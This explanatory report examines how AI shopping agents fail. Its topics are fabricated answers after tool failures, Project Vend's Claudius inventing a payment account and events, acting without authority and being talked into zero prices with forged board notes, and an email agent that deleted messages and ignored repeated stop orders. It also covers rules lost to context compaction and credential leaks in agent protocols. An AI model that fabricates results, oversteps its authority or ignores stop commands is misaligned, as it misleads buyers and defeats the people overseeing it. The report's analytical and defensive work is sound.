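Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly ever called a tool, so the planted errors had almost nothing to corrupt. Its error rate rose only from 94.9% to 95.4%. A tester who looked only at the size of that change would have rated it the most robust of the seven models.

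In the shoe order, the equivalent would be an agent that writes "Order placed, arriving Friday" alongside a checkout call that never runs. Gurram suggests that, besides rejecting such answers, the harness could use the model's built-in call format or stop the output as soon as the model has written a call.

### Reading a result that contains no answer

Even when the call runs, the reply may lack what the agent needs. A merchant's server might be down, or it might return a cart with no delivery date. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied what a model reports to the user in these cases.

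The researchers wrote 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems, including orders and inventory. Each asked for one exact value, such as the stock level of a product, which the model could get only from a tool. The test harness forced the model to call the tool, then returned an unusable result every time, even when the model retried. The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 questions that the tool could answer, according to its description.

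The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value the tool had not supplied, or if it declined to answer and gave a false reason, such as a company policy that did not exist. With instructions typical of a deployed agent, 14.1% of answers were dishonest, and all but one of these presented a value. The rate depended mainly on whether the tool reported its own failure:

| What the tool returned | Status in the reply | Dishonest answers |
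|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | ok | 18.6% |
| A reply without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

The 45.3% rate probably overstates the risk to buyers. Sethi and colleagues count an answer as dishonest if it invents a number or repeats the unusable text as though it were the value. "The price is [REDACTED]" is a bad answer, but it would hardly mislead a buyer. The rate for outdated information is lower but matters more for shopping, because an old price looks the same as a current one. If the agent relies on an old stock count for the shoes, the buyer has no way to tell.

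The zeros are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that most failed runs contained a failed call or an empty lookup from which the agent did not recover, because an agent can report an error truthfully and still fail to complete the order. Sethi and colleagues also asked for a single value in a short exchange, where an error message is hard to overlook, whereas in a long order the agent may have made several more calls since the error. Some of the empty lookups would also count as "no data" in the table, where the rate was 8.1%.

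### A one-line remedy

Sethi and colleagues reduced the problem with a short addition to the model's instructions. Before it answers, the model must print either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and it must choose FAILED if the tool did not return a usable value. Dishonest answers fell from 97 of the 688 (14.1%) to 6 (0.87%). The change improved 92 answers and made one worse.

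Telling the model to check the result worked less well. 6.5% of answers were dishonest when the researchers added this instruction to the existing ones, and 4.5% when they used it to replace the instruction to rely on the tool. Sethi and colleagues argue that the status line works because it gives the model something it is allowed to write when it has no answer, whereas the instructions otherwise require a value. They examined the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails.

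The line also helped in three of those frameworks, though less. In CrewAI, for example, the share of dishonest answers fell from 28.3% to 6.1%. When the model printed FAILED, the answer that followed was honest more than 99% of the time. When it left the line out, it made up a value in nearly half of cases. Software can read the line, so a harness could hold back any answer that lacks it.

However, every tool in the test failed, so the results can't show how often the instruction makes a model print FAILED when a tool has returned a valid value. Too many of these false alarms would make a shopping agent abandon orders. The main results also come from one model. A larger model from the same family graded the answers, and one person checked 30 of them. Without the instruction, the problem also appeared in three other models.

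An operator could also have the harness turn every blank, redacted or outdated field into an explicit error before the model sees the reply. The model reported explicit errors honestly almost every time. Sethi and colleagues suggest this fix but did not test it. In the shoe example, a cart with no delivery date would reach the model as "error: delivery date missing". Code can easily detect a blank field, but it needs a timestamp from the merchant to detect an outdated price.

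The experiment covered questions rather than purchases, but a checkout can fail in the same way. Suppose the merchant's server replies "ok" but omits the order number. An agent that reads only the status will tell the buyer that the shoes are on the way. An agent can also make the opposite error, mistaking a successful order for a failed one, and may then place the order again.

### A payment account that did not exist

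The best-documented false payment instruction comes from a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop for Anthropic's staff. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

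Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time Claudius directed them to an account it had made up. Anthropic does not report how many people tried to pay it or whether any money went astray.

If Claudius had put the wrong payee in a tool call, the payment service might have returned an error because the account did not exist. Instead, Claudius gave the account to customers in ordinary messages, which no payment software checks before a person acts on them. If the invented name had belonged to a real user, that user could have received the money. It is safest to store the payee in the harness, which can insert the correct account into every message so that the model never has to write it.

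Claudius made up other business facts. On March 31, 2025, it described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, it said it might look for another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

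At the end of the episode, Claudius's notes recorded another invented event, a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or why it stopped. Claudius relied on its notes to remember anything that no longer fit in its context, which made false notes a particular risk. It could later read an invented fact as a record of something that happened.

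### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's report on the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful shop. Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a tool that creates payment links, so that the shop could collect money before ordering goods. The report does not present the tool as a fix for the invented account, but it ought to help with that too, because the model only has to copy a link instead of recalling an account name. The model could still copy the link wrongly, so it would be safer for the harness to send it directly.

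Anthropic considers a new procedure one of the most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius answered product requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. Its new instructions made it check both with its research tools first. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the answers were more realistic. For the shoe order, the same procedure would mean giving a delivery date from the merchant's server instead of saying "Friday should be fine." Anthropic also withheld access to a payment interface, so Claudius had to go through a person to buy anything.

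A second agent that acted as Claudius's manager did less well. It ran on the same model, and when Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, it approved the request about eight times as often as it refused. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. This is weak evidence against AI supervision in general, but it suggests that a copy of the same model makes a poor check because it is likely to miss the same problems.

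Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, so its results can't show how much each contributed. Some unauthorized actions continued. After a staff member reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to do so, and the wage was below California's minimum. Claudius dropped the idea only after another employee objected.

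### Shops and purchases in 2026

Later experiments gave agents bigger budgets. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. According to SFist (2026), Luna was built with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a corporate credit card, a $100,000 limit and an instruction to make a profit. It got the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule any staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna also handled hiring, pricing and supplier relations. The shop's odd stock included four copies of a book about mushrooms, two boxes of a knockoff Connect Four game and many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

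Andon Labs then opened a café in Stockholm. According to the company's account, which Willison (2026) relays, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for the kitchen, which had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes also kept spoiling, so Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for sandwiches that needed fresh tomatoes.

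Mona's 120 eggs and Smith's 72 are superficially similar failures that would need different checks. Smith's eggs had no basis in his request, so a program that compared the cart with the list would have caught them. Mona had a general instruction to stock a café, and eggs are a reasonable thing for a café to buy. A check would have needed information about the kitchen, which had no stove, to stop that order. The shoe order is more like Smith's because it specifies one item, a price ceiling and a date.

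Even a well-defined purchase can go wrong if the agent lacks a relevant fact. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* describes Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment in which agents traded on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its owner a snowboard that the owner already had. The agents had interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, but such an interview may not cover everything a person owns.

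The same article recounts a test in which the Wall Street Journal's newsroom took over Claudius. Nearly 70 journalists had access to it, and they twice persuaded it to cut all its prices to zero, once with forged notes from a board meeting. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt. This time Claudius acted on a document it had been given instead of inventing the board meeting itself, so a check for hallucinations would have found a source for the decision and allowed it.

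## Drift after a model update, a data change or a long task

Drift is a change in a system's behavior over time that its operator did not intend. The word covers three problems. The company that provides the model may replace or adjust it. Prices, products and customers may change while the model stays the same. The agent may also lose part of its instructions during one long task, such as a $120 spending limit on the order it is placing.

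These kinds of drift need different remedies, even though they look alike to the buyer, who sees only that orders that used to succeed now fail. For instance, testing a new model before adopting it does not help an agent that loses track of its budget halfway through an order.

### Model updates and what agents buy

An operator that uses a model through an API does not control when the model changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) explains that a provider can change the model's internal parameters, its safety rules or the servers it runs on while the API stays the same. It cites three faults that Anthropic reported in 2025, which occurred without any change to the API. They included routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests and a bug that put stray characters into the output.

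The most detailed evidence on shopping comes from a mock store called ACES (Agentic e-Commerce Simulator). Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built it for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) to find out what makes an agent choose one product over another. Each page shows eight products in two rows of four, taken from Amazon listings in categories such as toothpaste and washing machines. The agent sees a screenshot and puts one product in the cart. The researchers shuffle the positions and vary the prices, ratings and labels at random, so they can tell which of these caused a change in the agent's choices.

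They first gave seven models tasks with only one right answer. When the instructions named a budget, a color or a brand, the models rarely failed. Only the oldest Claude model ever missed the budget, in 4.0% of runs. The harder tests showed eight listings that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or slightly better rated, and left the agent to notice. These are the shares of runs in which it picked one of the other seven:

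| Model | One listing 1% cheaper | One listing 10% cheaper | One listing rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models generally did better, but an upgrade could still make an agent worse at something. Between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the failure rate for the small discount fell from 21.0% to 0.5%, while the failure rate for the better rating rose from 6.7% to 28.7%. An operator who tested only prices would have approved the upgrade and missed the second change. (The stakes in the discount test are low. On a $99 pair of shoes, 1% is 99 cents.)

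Most shopping has no single right answer, so the researchers also measured preferences by asking for a good product in each category with no further requirements. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch in 45% of runs, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models favored the top row of the page, but GPT-4.1 leaned toward the leftmost column and Sonnet 4 toward the middle two. Adding a "Sponsored" label to a product made all three less likely to choose it, while an "Overall Pick" label made them much more likely to choose it.

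During the study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the finished Gemini 2.5 Flash and withdrew the preview version. The researchers reran part of the experiment with the same products at the same prices. A different brand became the most popular in both office lamps and toilet paper. The Fitbit Versa's share of purchases fell by 25.1 percentage points, and Kenmore's share of washing machine purchases fell by 25.6.

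The update also changed which part of the screen the model preferred. To measure this, the researchers fitted a standard model of choice in which each product j has a score U_j, the sum of its own appeal and an effect for its position. The probability that the agent picks it is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)]

If two equally appealing products share a column, the agent picks the one in the top row exp(b) times as often as the one below it, where b is the top-row effect. The preview version had a b of −0.071, which gives a ratio of 0.93, and the finished version had a b of 0.586, which gives 1.80. On a page of eight equally appealing products, the top row's share of purchases would have risen from 48% to 64%. Allouah and colleagues correctly report that the preference reversed, but the preview version favored the bottom row so slightly that the change is better described as going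 from almost no preference to a strong preference for the top row.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. The researchers ran the same experiment in early August and late September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no statistically significant change. Gemini 2.5 Flash's top-row effect rose from 0.344 to 0.659, which means it went from picking the upper of two equal products 1.4 times as often as the lower one to 1.9 times as often. The increase is more than five times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An unannounced update by Google would explain it, but the study does not establish the cause.

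Operators cannot easily remove these preferences with instructions. When the researchers told the agents to ignore position, the top row kept an advantage with all three models. Telling the agents that the buyer was price-sensitive worked better: it more than tripled the weight they gave to price and shrank most of the position effects, though it did not eliminate them. Replacing the screenshot with a plain list of product data did not help much either. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from last to first in such a list raised its chance of selection about sevenfold, from 4.1%. The order of products therefore still matters when a merchant sends agents a product feed instead of a web page.

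Sellers have more to lose from this kind of drift than the buyer of the shoes. The buyer has fixed the size, maximum price and delivery date, and an update is more likely to change which acceptable pair the agent picks than to make it break those limits. A seller could lose a quarter of its sales to agents overnight without having changed anything. In another ACES experiment, a second AI model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buying agent. This raised the product's share by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying model. A seller who tailors a description to an agent may have to redo it after each update.

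The ACES agents saw one page of eight products, could not open individual product pages, and used 2025 models without extended reasoning. The effect sizes probably differ for models from late 2026.

### The GPT-4 dispute of 2023

The best-known evidence that a model can change while people are using it predates shopping agents. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. In March, 52% of its answers to 50 coding problems ran without editing, but by June only 10% did. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%.

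A change in formatting explains much of the fall from 52% to 10%. The June version of GPT-4 had added text around its code that was not part of the program, and the first version of the study counted this as a failure without checking whether the code was correct. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputed many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 had become less capable. According to The Decoder's *Study shows evidence of degradation in ChatGPT's performance since March*, the additions were triple quotation marks before and after the code, and the quality of the code seemed about the same.

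The prime-number result is harder to dismiss. The first version of the study used only primes. When the critics tried composite numbers, they found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", so neither could do the task. A later version of the study added 500 composites, of which the March model recognized about 70%, and accuracy still fell between March and June. The two results may differ because the critics left out composites with small factors, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites, including even numbers, which are easy to identify. Both sides found that the June model no longer worked through the steps when asked to. The average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June.

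AI as Normal Technology distinguishes a model's capability (what it can do) from its behavior (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Providers adjust behavior often and cheaply, and these changes can break software even if the capability is intact. For example, an update might lead a model to put quotation marks around its tool calls. The agent would still pick the right shoes, but a harness that expects a bare tool call would reject the order.

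### Changes in the shop and its customers

An agent can also drift while its model stays the same. Let X be the input (the buyer's request and whatever the tools return) and let Y be the right outcome, such as the correct cart. The change can be in P(X), how often each kind of input occurs, or in P(Y|X), which outcome is right for a given input.

P(X) changes when a shop starts selling children's shoes, when winter brings requests for waterproof boots, or when a new group of customers writes in another language. Each request still has the same right answer as before, but the agent gets more of the requests it handles badly. Say it makes mistakes in 1% of orders for simple products and 5% of orders for products with many colors and sizes. If the second group grows from 20% of orders to 60%, the overall error rate changes from

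0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

to

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.4%

The error rate nearly doubles, although the agent is no worse at either kind of order.

P(Y|X) changes when the same request needs a different answer. If a merchant shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, the answer to "Can I still return these after six weeks?" changes from yes to no. In the shoe order, suppose express delivery goes up from $12 to $15. The total rises from $118.92 to $121.92, so an agent that repeats last week's correct purchase will now exceed the ceiling.

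Whether a change affects P(X) or P(Y|X) depends on what the agent can see. If the merchant's server returns the new delivery price, the price is part of X, and the agent has a new input that it can handle correctly. If the agent relies on an old price in its notes, its input stays the same while the right answer changes. Fetching current data therefore lets the agent see the change. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, similarly advise operators to look up suppliers' policies that change often instead of trusting what the model learned in training, but they warn that an outdated document can make a wrong answer look well supported.

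The merchant's software is part of the agent's world too, and a renamed checkout function can cause the tool-choice errors described earlier.

An operator can spot a change in P(X) by comparing this month's logged requests with last month's. A change in P(Y|X) takes longer to find because someone has to learn what the right answer was, and often no one does until a buyer returns the goods or disputes the charge.

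### An email agent that forgot to ask

Drift during a long task can arise within a single afternoon. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and long contexts are expensive, so many harnesses use context compaction, which replaces older context with a short summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, that instruction is no longer in the model's context.

In February 2026, an agent built with the open-source framework OpenClaw started deleting messages from an email inbox without permission. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told to. According to Yue's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

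Yue told the agent to stop three times in three minutes, in increasingly blunt terms, but it carried on until Yue ran to the computer and shut it down. Compaction can explain why the agent lost the original instruction, but not why it didn't act on the three new ones. Those messages may have waited in a queue until the agent finished its run, though no published account establishes this.

The accounts also differ on the damage. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. The explanation comes from Yue, and no one has published the agent's logs. Fortune notes that Yue had tested the agent for weeks, but the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the tests could not have revealed the problem.

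*Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) uses the case as a warning about agents that shop. "Ask me before you buy" is the same sort of instruction as "ask me before you delete", and reading dozens of product pages can fill an agent's context just as a large inbox does.

### How often compaction erases a rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026, not the Chen who led the GPT-4 study) measured the effect in a controlled test. Each simulated session began with a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, followed by a long stretch of ordinary work and then a request that the agent could fulfill only by breaking the rule. Software checked the agent's last tool call for the forbidden action, so the result did not depend on anyone's judgment.

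There were nine rules and seven models, and each combination ran three times under each condition. The figures are the shares of runs in which the agent broke the rule:

| Model | No rule given | Rule still in context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
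| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

No model broke a rule that was still in its context, but after compaction the agents broke the rules in 30% of runs. Two models did worse after compaction than with no rule, and Chen suggests that a summary which presents the task as normal business can be more harmful than silence. Each model's figure comes from only 27 runs, so those differences could be due to chance. The overall effect is better established, because a larger test with five of the models found that rule-breaking increased by 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 43.

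Violations of the $100 spending limit rose by 43 percentage points. That corresponds to 9 of 21 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be about 24% to 63%. Violations of the other four rules that an organization might set for itself, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, rose by 33 to 67 points. Violations of rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's Social Security number, rose by 6 points on average. Training does not teach a model to stop at $100, or at $120 in the shoe order, so the model has no such limit to follow once the number is gone from its context.

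Further tests suggest that the agents broke the rule because it was missing from the summary. Chen had a language model check whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke it in 38% of the 315 runs where it was missing and in none of the 90 where it remained. Context length did not explain the violations, since GLM-5.1 never broke a rule in a long context that had not been compacted. It did so in 60% of runs when it got a summary without the rule, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary.

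GLM-5.1's good result in the table depended on its own summaries. It broke the rules in 7% of runs when it used them, but in 53% when it had to work from summaries by DeepSeek's model. If an operator tests one model as the agent and then has a cheaper one write the summaries, the test doesn't cover the system that buyers will use.

As the length limit for summaries fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

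These rates do not predict how often a real shopping agent would overspend, because Chen compacted every session aggressively and then always asked for something forbidden. The shoe order would fail this way only if two plausible conditions both held: the harness compacted after the product search, and the shop's only pair in size 10 cost $126. The effect does occur with LangMem, a widely used memory library for agents. DeepSeek's model broke the rules in 95% of 20 runs with the library's summarizing component.

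### Where to keep the rule

The location of the rule made a large difference. Chen gave three models the same five organizational rules through four different channels and then compacted the context:

| Where the rule was | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| User's standing instruction | 50 points |
| Entry in the agent's memory | 45 points |
| Output of a tool | 33 points |

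A system message holds the operator's fixed instructions, and the harness in this test did not compact it. A shop could put its own policies there. But the buyer sets the $120 ceiling in an ordinary message, which was the most exposed of the four places. Yue's instruction to the email agent was also an ordinary message.

Storing the rule outside the text that the harness compacts, and re-inserting it word for word after every compaction, cut violations to 0% in all seven models. The rules averaged about 47 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), under 0.5% of a context of 10,000 tokens or more. Re-inserting the rule did not make the agents overcautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions, such as purchases under the limit, compared with 90% when the rule had stayed in the context.

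A simpler fix is to keep the oldest messages and compact only the later ones. This also gave 0% violations in Chen's test, where the rule always came first. It would not protect a condition the buyer adds halfway through, such as "nothing with leather".

Outsiders who control text that the agent reads can make it lose a rule, and re-inserting the rule does not fully protect against them. Re-insertion also works only for rules that the harness can identify and quote. The shoe order is an easy case because software can store "total at most $120", "size 10" and "delivery by Friday" as separate fields when the buyer makes the request. An unstated preference, such as the buyer's dislike of bright colors, is harder to store. For the price ceiling, the operator can add a spending limit enforced outside the model, which applies even if the model loses track of the ceiling.

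### A simulation of gradual decline

Some writers use "drift" differently, to mean that agents get steadily worse the longer they run. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) simulated 847 workflows, in which the success rate fell from 87.3% to 50.6% and people had to step in about three times as often. Rath did not observe any deployed agents, so these figures show only what would follow from the simulation's assumptions about how agents behave.

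The comparison is also partly circular. Rath sorts workflows into stable and drifting ones using a score that includes how often people had to step in, then reports that people stepped in more often in the drifting group.

One remedy Rath proposes is to summarize the agent's history at regular intervals, which halves the drift in the simulation. But in Chen's experiments with actual models, summarizing the history erased the rules. An operator who tries this remedy should re-insert the rules after each summary.

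### Measuring a change between versions

The usual way to catch drift is a regression test, which reruns a fixed set of tasks after each change and compares the results with earlier ones. Abbas and colleagues define a simple statistic for it:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request, and g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the old and new versions' outcomes for it, such as answering, asking a person or authorizing a payment. In practice, D is the share of test cases whose outcome differs between the two versions. If 15 of 500 test orders come out differently, D is 3%.

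D counts improvements as well as failures. If 9 of the 15 orders went from wrong to right and 6 went from right to wrong, the error rate would fall despite the 6 new failures, so someone should look at all 15.

The statistic can also miss a serious change. If the outcome is "authorize the payment", a version that buys size 9 scores the same as one that buys size 10. Abbas and colleagues therefore advise operators to check separately that the answers are correct. A shop could also define the outcome as the combination of item, size, quantity, payee, total and delivery date.

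An agent's randomness will produce some differences even when nothing has changed. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each order right, the chance that two runs of the same order disagree, one right and one wrong, is

2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.98%

That is about 10 orders in 500, so finding 15 is only weak evidence of drift. The operator should run the old version twice, measure how often the two runs differ, and then compare D with that figure.

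### How many test orders are enough

Suppose an agent made mistakes in 1% of orders before an update, and the operator wants to know if the rate is now 2%. A test of 100 orders is too small to show the difference, because the old version would make one mistake on average and the new version two, and either could easily make none.

The number of orders needed depends on how often the operator is willing to be wrong. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, the standard approximation is

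n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the old error rate, p₁ is the new one, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. With p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.02, n comes to 793, or about 800 test orders. The old version would make about 8 mistakes in that many orders and the worse one about 16, and the operator would raise the alarm at 13.

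This assumes the operator knows the old error rate exactly. If the operator has to estimate it from a test of the same size, each version needs about 1,800 orders. The orders should also differ from one another, because some models fail the same tasks every time. If 100 orders were run eight times each, one difficult order could account for eight mistakes.

Detecting an increase in rarer errors takes a far larger test, about 8,000 orders for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. For a mistake as costly as paying the wrong company, checking the payee in code on every order makes more sense than estimating how often the model gets it wrong.

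### Deciding whether to accept an update

Chishti and colleagues propose that operators treat a model update like any other software change and hold it back until it passes their own tests. The operator writes down what the system must do, groups the tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and sets a threshold for each group. A single overall score could hide the most expensive failures among many successes. A shop might require every test order to have the right payee and stay within the buyer's spending limit, but accept a few orders in which the agent overlooks a slightly better-rated shoe.

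Their own trial shows how hard it is to interpret a small test. They gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, three to five times each. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change. But identical prompts also gave different results from run to run, so the failure could have been chance. The formatting results are more useful because a shopping agent's tool calls are structured data, and tasks that required structured data changed more between models than password or database functions did.

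The test set also needs maintenance. Abbas and colleagues recommend a permanent set of cases to check whether the system has kept its earlier abilities, and a fresh set that reflects current conditions. The expected answers in the permanent set can go out of date. For example, if the delivery charge is no longer $12 but the expected answer still is, the test will mark a correct order as a failure. Yue's experience suggests adding some orders long enough to trigger compaction.

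Automatic monitoring between tests can give false alarms. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulated a monitor that compares 100 recent entries of an agent's written reasoning with a reference sample of 500. When they set the alarm threshold by comparing two 250-entry halves of the reference sample, the monitor flagged about 90% of the high-risk agents that had not changed, because an average of 100 entries varies more than an average of 250. Setting the threshold with samples of 500 and 100 entries, as in actual use, solved the problem.

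After a provider releases a new version, Narayanan and Nagaraj propose suspending the agent until it passes a full new round of tests, because the old reference sample describes a model that is no longer running. They wrote this rule for banks, but a shoe shop might prefer to keep selling and have a person approve each order in the meantime.

Both proposals work best when the operator knows that an update is coming. Some providers offer fixed, dated versions of a model but eventually withdraw them, as Google did with the Gemini preview during the ACES study. If a provider changes a model without notice, the operator can only repeat the tests on a schedule. With weekly tests, an agent could place orders for up to seven days on a model the operator hasn't tested.

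## Misconfigured interfaces that expose payment credentials

A payment credential can leak even when the model makes no mistake. The limited token in the shoe order is worth little to a thief, but creating it requires the operator's secret API key, and charging it requires the merchant's. Programs must store these keys, send them with each request and check them on arrival. A wrong setting at any of these steps can expose a key to outsiders or give them access without one.

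### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do. Authorization here means the permissions attached to a key or an account, rather than the buyer's permission for a purchase. When the merchant's back office requests a refund on the shoes, the payment provider has to check that the request comes from the merchant and that the key is allowed to make refunds.

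Most API keys are bearer credentials, so anyone who holds the key passes as its owner. Once a key leaks, the provider can't tell the thief from the merchant, and only the key's permissions limit the damage. If the stolen key can look up orders but not refund them, the thief can learn a lot about the customers but can't move their money.

The same limits apply to an agent's own mistakes. The expected loss per order is at most

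p × L

where p is the chance that the agent misuses the credential and L is the most that the credential lets it lose. Suppose p is one in 100,000. With the limited token, L is $118.92, and the expected loss is about a tenth of a cent. If a merchant gives its customer service agent a secret key that could refund a month's sales of $500,000, the figure is $5. The agent is equally reliable in both cases.

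### Three platforms and 33 flaws

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) looks for flaws that an attacker could exploit regardless of which model the agent runs on. It covers three platforms with different designs. CoralOS is a server that an operator runs to coordinate several agents, with payments in cryptocurrency. Fetch.ai's uAgents is a programming framework whose agents find one another through a central directory. The third is AP2, the mandate protocol that Google started, for which Louck examined the version 0.2.0 sample code.

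Louck found 11 flaws in CoralOS, 8 in uAgents and 14 in AP2, then grouped them by cause:

| Root cause | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The platform accepts directory or marketplace entries without checking that they are genuine | 3 |
| The platform takes the payment destination from a source it has not verified | 3 |
| A credential is visible in a log, a web address or an unprotected file | 4 |
| The software checks a payment and records it in separate steps, so two requests can both pass | 9 |
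| The server does not enforce what a caller may do | 13 |
| The model obeys instructions hidden in another agent's description | 0 |
| Several causes, in an attack that chains three of the other flaws | 1 |

The count of zero covers only flaws whose main cause is hidden instructions. One CoralOS flaw can still deliver such instructions to the model, and whether they work depends on the model. Louck describes the group of 13 as cases where a server authenticates callers but doesn't limit what they can do, yet the group includes a server that authenticates nobody.

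Louck carried out 11 of the 33 attacks against running software: nine on CoralOS, one on uAgents and one on AP2. Another 20 findings come from reading the code. Of the remaining two, one follows from the live uAgents result, and Louck reproduced the other by running the faulty function. (The accompanying dataset, Louck's *AIP-Bench* (2026), lists one of the nine CoralOS attacks as code-only.)

Louck reports a 100% success rate for every attack run live. An attacker who already has the necessary position, such as access to a server's logs, therefore doesn't need luck or a model that is easy to manipulate. Every test starts from that position, so the rate doesn't apply to thieves who lack it.

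Six of the findings bear directly on payment credentials:

| Finding | Where | How Louck established it |
|---|---|---|
| A secret in a web address that default logging records | CoralOS | Live |
| Unencrypted wallet keys on disk | uAgents | Code only |
| Signed mandates in debug logs | AP2's Python and Go samples | Code only |
| Merchant tools open to any caller | AP2's Python sample | Code and live |
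| A credential service that does not check its caller | AP2's Python sample | Code only |
| A credential service that trusts the email address in a message | AP2's specification | Code only |

### Configuration files and keys on disk

A harness needs keys to call other companies' tools, and developers often write them straight into a configuration file. Many agents now connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard with its own configuration files. If a developer publishes a project's code with a configuration file that contains keys, the keys become public too.

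GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) counts 24,008 unique secrets exposed in MCP configuration files. GitGuardian sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, so it benefits from reporting a large number. Among the secrets that still worked, the most common were Google API keys (19.2%), PostgreSQL connection strings (14%), and keys for the web services Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search (11% to 12% each). None of these is a payment key, but they make up only about two thirds of the working secrets, and the rest may include payment keys.

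The database connection strings matter most to a shop, because each contains a database's address and usually a password, and one for an order database could expose customer and payment records. GitGuardian's count is evidence of leaked keys that could have given access to payment data, but it does not establish that any payment data leaked. According to Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, these files can also give access to cloud accounts, and a thief needs little technical knowledge to use such a file.

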